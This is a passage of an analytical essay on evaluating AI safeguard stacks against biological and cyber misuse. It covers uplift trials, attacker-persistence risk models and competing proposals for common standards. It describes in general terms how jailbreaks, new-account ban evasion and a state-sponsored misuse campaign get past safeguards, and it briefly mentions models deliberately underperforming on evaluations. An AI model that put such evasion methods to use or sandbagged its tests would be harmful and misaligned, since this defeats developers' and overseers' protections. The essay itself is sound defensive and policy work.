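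Only the last input comes from testing the safeguards. In their model, Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, that they are spread evenly through the year, that each takes at least two weeks, and that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They further assume that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not safeguards hinder them, and gain nothing from making more than a fixed number of requests a day. They admit that some of these assumptions are false but believe that a developer can make them all cautious.

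An attacker who meets very strong safeguards will probably go back to textbooks or to an open-weight model with no filters. The equation assumes that the attacker keeps trying the safeguarded assistant, so strong enough safeguards could appear to make the world safer than if the assistant didn't exist. A cautious developer can prevent this by never setting the attacker's chance of success below the chance without AI.

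The developer in the example releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below *T*. Red-teaming continues after the release, and testers may search the internet and black markets for new jailbreaks. If the forecast risk then approaches *T*, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

The month is arbitrary, so Clymer and colleagues check it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still have to finish their projects. A month is therefore soon enough in that case. They acknowledge that the method doesn't suit harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

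### A small version with invented numbers

Suppose 100 people a year set out to build a weapon. With an AI assistant that has no safeguards, the project takes 90 requests, which at one a day is three months. Without AI, it takes a year. Anyone who completes the work has a 10 per cent chance of success, and anyone who stops early fails. Experts guess that 40 of the 100 would persist for three months, 15 for six months, 6 for nine months and 2 for a year.

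The red team needs 60 days of evasion to get all 90 requests answered, and would have been banned ten times in that period. In a separate test, opening a new account takes three days. The ten bans therefore add 30 days, which brings the evasion to 90 days and the whole project to six months.

| | Length of the project | Attackers who persist | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 months | 2 | 0.2 |
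| Assistant without safeguards | 3 months | 40 | 4.0 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 6 months | 15 | 1.5 |

The safeguards deter 25 of the 40 people who would otherwise have finished, but the assistant still adds 1.3 successes a year. If the developer's limit is one a year, it can't release the model. If it then tightens the identity check so that getting a new account takes 12 days, bans add 120 days to the project, which now takes nine months, and only six people persist. The assistant then adds 0.4 successes a year, which is below the limit, so improving one component has changed the decision about the whole system.

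Now go back to the original identity check and change only the guess about how many people persist for six months:

| Persist for six months, out of 100 | Expected successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 30 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The stack and the red team's results are the same in every row, but the added risk varies ninefold and the release decision changes. A longer red-team exercise wouldn't resolve the uncertainty, which is about how long attackers will keep trying.

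### What uplift trials have measured

Randomised trials can replace some of the guesses about how much AI improves an attacker's chance of success. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the comparison has to be with what people can already do using conventional tools. A correct answer from an AI adds little risk if anyone could find it in a library.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks used safer materials to model steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people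 completed the three core tasks. The staff assessing the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

| Completed all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The result amounts to four people out of 77 with AI and five out of 76 without, so it shows no significant difference but can't rule out an important one. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. On growing cells, for example, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.059). An analysis of all the tasks together, which the researchers designed after seeing the results, estimated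 that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The forecasts were wrong about the kind of quantity that the example safety case takes from experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. As a group, they expected AI to more than double the completion rate.

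A low completion rate could mean that novices lacked practical skill or that the AI misled them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for one task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as choosing the right materials, and 12 of them (21 per cent) completed the task. The new analysis found that many of the 56 had used the wrong materials or method in their last attempt. Only 29 had a workable plan, so the success rate at the practical stage could be as high as 41 per cent. The people with bad plans might have failed in the laboratory even with good ones. But models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so the trial's result is a poor guide to current models. The trial was also run with safety classifiers switched off, so it measured the models' abilities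 rather than the protection provided by a stack of safeguards.

On computer-based tasks the effect was much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study was only partly randomised. Ten participants alternated between the two conditions on successive tasks, while the other 47, who had technical backgrounds, mostly did one long task each under a single condition. AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. Safeguards seem to have made little difference, since 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed. That finding also comes from 2025 models.

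The 1.4 result measures success at physical tasks, while the 4.16 result measures accuracy on written or coded answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word doesn't specify which quantity a study estimates. A developer who put 4.16 into a risk model as the increase in successful attacks would be assuming that everything after the planning stage is equally easy with or without AI.

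Neither trial compared AI with safeguards to AI without them, though that comparison would show most directly what a full set of safeguards prevents. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 Anthropic trial that came closer. It had 30 experts in three groups and used both an ordinary Claude 3 model and one trained only to be helpful. It found no significant uplift, so there was little uplift for safeguards to remove. Repeating the trial with a current model would be more informative.

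Volunteers also differ from attackers. In the laboratory trial, they had materials and equipment but couldn't study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help. A real attacker might lack the equipment but be free to study and get help. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) adds that the threat may come from groups or institutions, which a trial of people working alone doesn't represent.

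### Checking estimates against real events

Developers could in principle compare a risk estimate with what happens after release, but for catastrophes this takes far too long. Suppose one estimate is 0.1 successful attacks a year and another is 0.01. If attacks occur independently, the chance of a year with none is 90 per cent under the first estimate and 99 per cent under the second, so a year without an attack does little to show which is more accurate. Ten such years would favour the lower estimate by about 2.5 to one, but by then the AI models and their safeguards would have changed many times. Some attempts may also go undetected, so a year with no recorded attacks may still have had some.

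Checking individual inputs is more practical. A developer can compare how long the red team took to evade the safeguards with how soon outsiders find a working jailbreak. It can also compare how much a ban is assumed to hinder attackers with how quickly banned users return. Researchers can also study whether tests of AI models predict results in the laboratory. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026) announces a project on that question.

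Cyberattacks provide more data because they are common. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded in a small number of cases. That gives a rough success rate for one capable attacker, which is not available for biology. The rate doesn't show how many of the break-ins would have happened without AI. In its case studies, Anthropic tries to judge uplift by how much AI increased an operation's speed, scale and depth, but there is no control group of the same attackers working without Claude.

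Trends in such records are also hard to interpret. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored the 832 banned accounts from 0 to 100 for risk. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year they studied to 56 per cent in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Some of the points come from Anthropic's classifiers, so changing the classifiers could change the scores.

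The same records cast doubt on sorting attackers by skill, as the example safety case does when it considers only novices. Claude graded each attacker's technical skill from the account's prompts and use of tools, and this grade had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score. The highest-risk accounts stood out for what they had the model do, such as moving from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

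Some of these data could help with estimates for biology. If the same filters and account checks protect against both kinds of misuse, the time an attacker needs to open a new account may be similar. Attackers' persistence and success rates probably won't carry over, because a hacker can try a method on hundreds of targets and see at once whether it worked, while someone making a pathogen needs materials, equipment and perhaps weeks to discover a mistake. Developers also need to respond faster to hacking. In one case Anthropic describes, an attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a developer that allowed a month to respond would be far too late.

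### Useful numbers and false precision

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. A developer that releases an AI model has already decided the risk is acceptable, and without a calculation its assumptions about attackers stay hidden. Writing them down lets others dispute each one. Some errors also cancel when a developer compares two stacks. In the invented example, tightening the identity check cut the added risk from 1.3 successes a year to 0.4. If the true number of attempts is ten times higher, both figures are ten times too low, but the tighter check still removes about 70 per cent of the added risk.

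The argument against such estimates is that they can look like measurements when they are mostly opinion. Suppose a model multiplies four inputs, each of which could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the product could easily be wrong by a factor of nine either way, and if they all point the same way, by a factor of 81. An estimate of 0.4 successes a year therefore can't show that the risk is below a limit of one. Cautious inputs don't solve this. Five inputs that are each too high by a factor of two make the result 32 times too high, and Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious estimates risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly.

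The objection is convincing against a single figure for residual risk, especially after experts misjudged the laboratory trial so badly, but it is weaker against using the same model to find which assumption a decision depends on. With the original identity check, the developer in the example stays within its limit only if no more than 12 of the 100 attackers would persist for six months. Experts may be unable to say whether the true number is five or 30, but the developer can still tell them and the public that its decision depends on whether the number is more than 12.

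## Proposals for a common standard and why none has been adopted

Each developer that publishes a risk estimate still chooses its own limit, red team and assumptions. In 2025 and 2026, four organisations proposed common standards for some of these choices. The proposals compete less than their titles suggest, because each would standardise a different thing. They cover the steps of an argument (AI Security Institute), the contents of a report (GovAI), a set of attacks (FAR.AI) and the way to describe a successful jailbreak (Frontier Model Forum).

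### Five steps and no pass mark

The AI Security Institute published its principles in 2025, along with a template of questions for developers to answer. A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions. The Institute suggests turning the developer's existing rules into requirements, so that a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement to prevent such use. The developer then lists its safeguards, collects evidence that they work and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it writes a justification, which the Institute would like outsiders to criticise and the public to see, with redactions if necessary.

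The evidence can come from red-teaming, existing datasets or automated attacks. The five steps do not require developers to test both single components and the whole stack, or to explain how the results relate.

A shared template makes documents easier to compare, since a reader can find each company's assumed attackers in the same place. But the requirement at the top has no number in it. One company could decide that its safeguards "prevent" cyberattacks if jailbreaks succeed once in 1,000 attempts, another could accept once in ten, and both could follow all five steps. The example safety case that Institute staff helped to write shows how to attach a number to such a requirement, but the developer still chooses the limit.

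### Seven recommendations for biology

Sudarshan and Righetti (2026) wrote GovAI's proposal, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Their seven recommendations come down to asking developers to:

- report results on shared benchmarks, by type of biological risk, along with false refusals of harmless requests
- report in a standard form how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards, and how well the model performs once they have
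- judge each major deployment configuration separately
- specify how safeguards will get stricter as uplift grows, even within one capability tier, and how new findings will change the assessment
- give vetted researchers wider access as models improve, with extra oversight wherever a restriction is relaxed

The model's performance after a bypass matters because a jailbreak can make its answers worse, and an attacker who gets past the safeguards may then get little useful help. Timm and colleagues cite recent research in which this drop in quality disappears as models become more capable, so developers shouldn't count on it for their strongest models.

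Sudarshan and Righetti think these recommendations are ready for use but don't cover enough. They write that today's evaluations mostly cover safeguards in and around the model and leave out other parts of the stack, such as access controls and monitoring after release. They therefore sketch a framework of questions about every part of the stack and suggest combining the answers into "safeguard levels", which would show whether a deployment's safeguards are adequate against a given type of attacker.

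Of the four proposals, only GovAI's would grade all the parts of a stack together, and this is the least finished part of its work. The difficult step is combining the parts, because a level has to reflect whether a strict identity check makes up for a filter that lets some attacks through, which depends partly on how many accounts the attacker can afford.

### A set of attacks to withstand

FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard and leaves open the question of how strong safeguards ought to be. Timm and colleagues accept that a full answer needs detailed risk modelling, but they argue that a minimum is much easier to define. They say a model should withstand widely available attacks that other developers already know how to stop. Version 1.0 of their Minimal Standard for Safeguards calls for safeguards that prevent any known or easily found jailbreak in a certain family from reliably producing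 usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The family consists of 67 building blocks and their more than 100 million valid combinations.

The standard does not require any particular component, though Timm and colleagues recommend several, including independent filters on inputs and outputs and monitoring of the model's reasoning and activations. A model fails the test if any attack succeeds on at least 75 per cent of the requests in one domain. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed.

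A clean result proves less than the wording of the standard suggests. FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations on each model. If none of them is a universal jailbreak, the 3/*n* rule implies that at most about 0.3 per cent of all combinations are. With 100 million combinations, that could still mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The figure is rough because FAR.AI spread its sample evenly over the main strategies, not over all combinations. A clean result is good evidence that an attacker is unlikely to find a universal jailbreak by chance with little effort, but it does little to show that none exists.

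The grader also affects which models pass. It counts an answer as a success only if the answer meets three automated criteria, for compliance, relevance and harmful content. Compared with human labels, the grader wrongly flagged only 2.3 per cent of safe answers but missed 23.6 per cent of successful attacks, and about a third of those in biology. At the biology rate, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would be expected to score 67 per cent, below the 75 per cent mark. The biology rate is based on few answers, and the grader must do better on some attacks, since FAR.AI did find universal jailbreaks in biology for an older Grok model. Timm and colleagues argue that the misses don't change their comparisons between models. That is convincing for gaps as large as theirs, but a pass mark needs a more accurate grader than a ranking does, because a weak model can pass if the grader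 misses successful attacks.

FAR.AI also bases its standard on what leading companies already do. This gives companies that lag behind a reason to catch up, and they can't easily call a requirement impossible when a competitor meets it. The leaders don't have to do anything new as long as the standard leaves out adaptive attacks, though FAR.AI says it will make the standard stricter over time.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

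The need for the fourth proposal became clear in June 2026, when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over what AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". Developers and government officials had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes officials improvising and passing on their concerns about the safeguards informally.

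Anthropic published a draft scale when it redeployed the model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* gives the date as 30 June. The Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale in November. Ferreira likens the Forum's scale to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate software flaws. The Forum's criteria of capability gain, scope and ease of deployment closely match three of the four in Anthropic's draft.

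Anthropic's version covers only cyberattacks and scores a jailbreak on four points:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | One technique works on more kinds of task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily |

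The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have scored high. A jailbreak that led to the same model behaviour today would get level 0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

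A severity level is therefore a poor measure of how strong a stack is. If a competitor released an unguarded model with the same abilities, every jailbreak of the guarded model would become less severe. If someone posted a secret technique online, its severity could rise without any change to the safeguards. Counting these outside changes suits Anthropic's stated purpose for the scale, which is to let developers and governments discuss the risk from each jailbreak in consistent terms. But the draft has no test for components and doesn't specify a level at which a developer should withdraw a model.

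### What the official texts require

The European Union has gone furthest towards a legal requirement. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate risks, including biological ones, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how companies that sign it can comply. The Commission also uses the Code to judge the methods of companies that don't sign. The Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary from February.

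According to Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models, the Code requires evaluations to have high scientific and technical rigour. Testers must draw out a model's abilities in ways that minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms. When a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for the limits of its assessment. A provider could meet all these requirements with its own attacks, grader and success rate.

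*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (Sudarshan, Kara and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this discretion makes providers' results hard to compare. It also finds that evaluations concentrate on the standard public product and less consistently cover trusted-access programmes, where a developer may have relaxed its safeguards. It makes nine recommendations, including that providers report how well their safeguards work and how robust they are. Some of the nine would need new guidance from the EU's AI Office or a revised Code.

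In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. In September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum commented on a NIST report on managing misuse risk, and a year later it commented on NIST's outline of a draft standard for testing and validating AI. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body for advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a release under the proposal, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

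The international standards bodies ISO and IEC work at a more general level. Their 2023 standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. An auditor can certify that a company has the right processes without attacking any of its models. ISO and IEC have also been developing ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI systems of all kinds.

| | Object tested | Attacker assumed | Measure | Pass mark | Who checks |
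|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute's five steps | Components, whole stack or both | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Developer's own requirement | Developer, with third parties |
| GovAI's recommendations | Each major deployment configuration | Several types, under the proposed levels | Shared benchmarks, false refusals, ease of bypass | None yet | Left open |
| FAR.AI's Minimal Standard | The service as customers meet it | Someone with public techniques who doesn't adapt | Share of harmful requests answered | No attack reaches 75% in any domain | FAR.AI |
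| Severity scale (Anthropic's draft) | One jailbreak | Someone with the tools already available | Level from 0 to 4 | None | Left open |
| EU Code of Practice | The model and its risks | Provider's choice | Provider's choice, with high rigour | Provider's own, with a safety margin | Provider, outside evaluators, AI Office |
| NIST guidance | AI models and systems | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | None | Nobody has to |
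| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's processes | None | Whether the processes exist and work | All requirements met | Auditors |

Only FAR.AI's proposal specifies both the attack and the pass mark. It can do so because it sets only a minimum standard, covers just two fields, and tests only against attacks that don't adapt.

### Required safeguards or required results

A standard could require developers to install particular safeguards, or it could set a required result and let them choose how to achieve it. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, takes the first approach. It argues that AI has "no common measuring stick". Under the proposal, NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires, and publish them within six months.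 This scheme is based on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories.

Aikido, which sells security software, argues for the second approach. It wants rules to set clear baselines for outcomes without "mandating a single implementation path", because detailed mandates can hold back better defences.

Prescribed safeguards are easier to inspect. An official can confirm that a laboratory has an airlock without waiting to see whether pathogens escape, and could likewise confirm that a developer keeps logs for 30 days or reviews flagged accounts within an hour. This advantage matters for safeguards whose results take months to measure, but much less for filters. In the experiment with seven safeguards, the token-anomaly statistic blocked none of the attacks in the main comparison, but it would have satisfied a rule requiring every model to have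 an input filter. All seven together also refused 83 per cent of harmless requests, so requiring more safeguards can make a product nearly useless.

A required result avoids these problems, but a developer can meet it with a set of safeguards that depends on a single layer. One such case arose just before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several versions of the model that OpenAI provided with different safeguards switched on. One test measured whether the model would help someone get around DNA order screening.

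| Version | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| All production safeguards on | 100% |
| Biology classifiers off, early version | 2.1% |
| Biology classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| No biology safeguards | 0% |

Earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio tested with the classifiers off had refused every request, so the 2.1 per cent was a surprise. Testing the finished product would not have revealed the fault, because the classifiers blocked everything. OpenAI fixed the fault after SecureBio reported it. SecureBio thinks the fix mattered because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, and because developers sometimes switch them off for trusted users.

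Under a standard that covered only the whole stack's results, the early version would have passed this test. But a list of compulsory safeguards might not have caught the fault either. OpenAI already trained its models to refuse such requests, so requiring this would have changed nothing. SecureBio found the weakness by testing one component with another switched off. A standard that named the components to test and set a required result for each, as well as for the whole stack, would resolve much of the disagreement between the two camps. They would still disagree about who picks the components and about safeguards such as account monitoring, for which there are hardly any good measures of results.

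### Stacks that differ and keep changing

Developers can reasonably object that no two safeguard stacks are alike. One company may rely on filters and another on identity checks, and both revise them constantly. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change with feedback and experience. On 6 November, a week after SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI sent updated launch candidates. A certificate issued in October would therefore have described versions that were never released to the public.

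Safeguard stacks vary and keep changing, so the usual proposal is to standardise the test rather than the stack. FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks on models from four companies without knowing how any of their stacks worked. Sudarshan and Righetti address the variation by having developers report on each configuration, and the changes by having them reassess when new findings emerge.

Tests also go out of date. MLCommons (2026) plans to revise its catalogue of jailbreaks as attackers invent new ones, while "preserving longitudinal stability" so that results from different years stay comparable. These aims conflict because, when testers add new attacks, they can keep old scores comparable only by running the new attacks on older models, which developers may have withdrawn or changed by then. Changes in stacks and attacks are a good reason to give results an expiry date, but they don't explain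 why developers can't all take the same test in the same month.

### Trade secrets and dangerous test sets

The AI Security Institute accepts that some details of safeguards are commercially sensitive and that a developer need not share all of them with everyone involved. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the risks in more detail. An outsider who can examine a developer's classifiers learns where they are weak, and a leak would help attackers. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

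Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically and rooms where auditors read documents on site. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its member firms, though competitors, have exchanged information on security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. Companies that share such sensitive material could probably agree on a private set of common tests too.

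Publishing the tests can also be dangerous. FAR.AI removed details of successful jailbreaks from its public report and offers the full version to governments, developers and established researchers on request. That protects the public, but it prevents most readers from checking the standard they are meant to trust. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI found the methods and results of many biological evaluations very opaque, and thought that avoiding dangerous disclosures was unlikely to be the full explanation.

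Evaluators are working on ways to test a model without revealing the questions even to its developer. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a collaboration on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which, as researchers at Google DeepMind put it, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The collaborators published the method but no score. An earlier demonstration, involving Anthropic and the British institute in 2024, used GPT-2, a very old model, and five rows of a public dataset in place of a confidential benchmark. The secure computation took just over a minute. These trials show that the idea works on a small scale, but not that it would work for a month of red-teaming against a full stack. MLCommons takes a simpler precaution with AILuminate, another of its benchmarks, by holding questions in reserve and rotating them.

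Secrecy is therefore a strong reason to restrict who can read the tests and the detailed results, but a weaker reason to reject common tests. Under several of these arrangements, developers can be tested on the same questions without the questions being published.

### Access for outside testers

A common component test requires developers to let someone switch parts of the stack on and off. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but it doesn't specify what any of these involves. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to fill the gap:

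| Level | What evaluators can do | What they are told | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts and read answers | Very little | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| 2 | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind an answer | A substantial amount | Big jumps in capability |
| 3 | Inspect the whole model and retrain it | Nearly everything | When a release depends on the results |

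Their subject is dangerous capabilities, and the levels fit safeguard tests less well. SecureBio found the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra by sending prompts to the different versions, which can fit within level 1. For tests of a stack, which safeguards outsiders can turn off matters more than whether they can see inside the model.

They also need time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. SecureBio first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, reported preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That left enough time to repair the fault, but one found in the final week might have been harder to fix without delaying the release.

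SecureBio reviewed its own work against AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions of an outside evaluation, such as sufficient technical access. A partial standard for access is therefore already in use, but it doesn't oblige developers to grant access, and OpenAI could decline next time. Researchers without an arrangement like SecureBio's have a harder time. AI Frontiers argues that developers need to give them effective channels for reporting the jailbreaks they find.

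Some proposals would put the assessors inside the company. GovAI researchers favour embedded assessments for risks that depend on internal systems. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would go further and station a team of federal examiners at each leading developer, with full access to its facilities and models, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. Embedded examiners could follow a safeguard stack through every update and observe how account monitoring operates, which an outside assessor with three weeks of access can't do. They might also come to share the company's view of what is normal, so their independence would need protecting.

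There is no agreement on who should employ the assessors. The Belfer Center at Harvard proposes licensed private auditors, authorised by the government, to enforce safeguards against biological misuse. The Institute for Security and Technology doubts that a new private industry makes sense when there are only about five leading developers, and thinks government assessors could be faster. The Frontier Model Forum says in a report that its members support outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the members.

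The evidence supports lack of access as an explanation for why there are no common component tests. Lack of access doesn't explain why there is no common system test, since anyone with an account and some money can attack a public service.

### An unsettled science

The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend an ideal combination of safeguards against biological misuse because measuring their resilience to new attacks is still "an active research area". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) still lists system evaluations and secure infrastructure for evaluation among the problems for researchers to work on. Nobody can measure how often the layers of a very strong stack of safeguards fail together, and estimates of how many people would be harmed at a given attack success rate rest mostly on expert guesses that have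 sometimes been badly wrong.

Those who want a partial standard now reply that it doesn't have to wait for all this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "establishing consensus safeguards today" and strengthening the rules as everyone learns more. One precedent is STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, which McCaslin and colleagues wrote in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. A reporting standard can specify what a report should contain without first settling how dangerous a given score is.

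This reply works for reporting rules and shared tests, which would be useful even if nobody could interpret them perfectly. It doesn't work for a pass mark meant to show that a model is safe, because that requires the missing science. A partial standard can also do harm if people mistake it for a complete one. FAR.AI suggests that governments could make its minimum a condition for buying AI systems. That would put pressure on the weakest developers, but it would also give every developer a commercial reason to train specifically against the 67 building blocks, and the test would then measure less and less of what a new attacker could do.

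### What developers gain from choosing their own measures

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI complains that developers reporting on their own safeguards usually compare a model with its predecessor, which can show progress but not whether a competitor is far ahead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* finds that companies' safety frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions.

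Many safety tests already exist, so a shortage of them doesn't explain the lack of a common standard. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which anyone had used on leading models by March 2024. The paper said there was no mechanism to ensure that major models were tested on the same benchmarks. Even good reporting varies from company to company. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and still had to check what each one included and left out.

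Developers have an incentive to avoid a common standard. A company that publishes a 3 per cent attack success rate may look less safe than competitors that publish nothing, and a company that can choose its own measure can pick one on which it does well. This does not prove that developers are deliberately blocking a standard, and some evidence suggests otherwise. Companies contributed to STREAM, and OpenAI has called for harmonised rules and gave SecureBio access that led to the discovery of a fault in OpenAI's own model. Still, the only one of the four proposals that came from the industry is a scale for grading jailbreaks, and it has no pass mark for companies.

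Outside groups have begun to remove part of this choice. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis each run the same tests on many models without needing the developers' agreement. Outsiders can test the whole system of any company that sells access to a model, but they need each company's consent to run a common test on its components. Neither the EU Code nor NIST's guidance specifies which components a developer must make available for such a test.

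## What a standard for both levels would have to specify

Other industries have already had to decide which parts of a product a manufacturer must open to testing, and how much the results count towards a claim about the whole product. AI researchers borrowed the idea of layered safeguards from them. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommended defence in depth to AI developers and pointed to its use in nuclear safety, aviation and cybersecurity. The older industries also have rules for combining the layers into an assessment of the whole, and these rules differ considerably between industries.

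### Four industries that test parts and wholes

A face-recognition gate at an airport has a matcher, which compares the traveller's face with a stored picture, and a spoof detector, which looks for masks and photographs. ISO's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) defines one pair of error rates for the spoof detector and another for the full system. ID R&D, a company that sells spoof detectors, gives an example with 1,000 attacks and 10,000 genuine users:

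| | Attacks that get through | Genuine users turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Spoof detector | 4 (0.4%) | 420 (4.20%) |
| Full system | 3 (0.3%) | 425 (4.25%) |

By definition, the second row comes from a test of the full system, so a laboratory can't calculate it from the first. The 2023 edition also introduced the sum of the two full-system rates at a single threshold, here 4.55 per cent, so a manufacturer can no longer get a perfect score by setting the detector so strictly that it turns many customers away. But the sum would be a poor measure for dangerous uses of AI, because doubling the number of successful attacks in this example would raise it only to 4.85 per cent.

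ISO assumes an attacker who looks for weaknesses. It grades attackers by their knowledge, proficiency, resources and motivation, and measures the most successful kind of attack within each grade. In its example, one system detects every attack of nine kinds and none of the tenth, while another detects 85 per cent of every kind. The first has the better average, but anyone who learns about the tenth kind can get past it every time. ISO warns that error rates may not hold for new kinds of attack or in another laboratory, and that slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. VU Security's *ISO/IEC 30107-3* points out that the standard has no levels to pass, and that the levels manufacturers advertise come from one laboratory's programme.

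Engineers in chemical plants are allowed to calculate more from the parts. IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), a standard for automatic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four levels by how often they fail when needed. A level 1 function cuts the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each higher level cuts it by another factor of ten. Where engineers need level 3, they may combine a level 1 and a level 2 system, which amounts to multiplying the failure rates. To do so, they must assess whether the layers are independent, diverse and physically separate, and whether one cause could disable several of them. For example, the same material might plug both a relief valve and a sensor.

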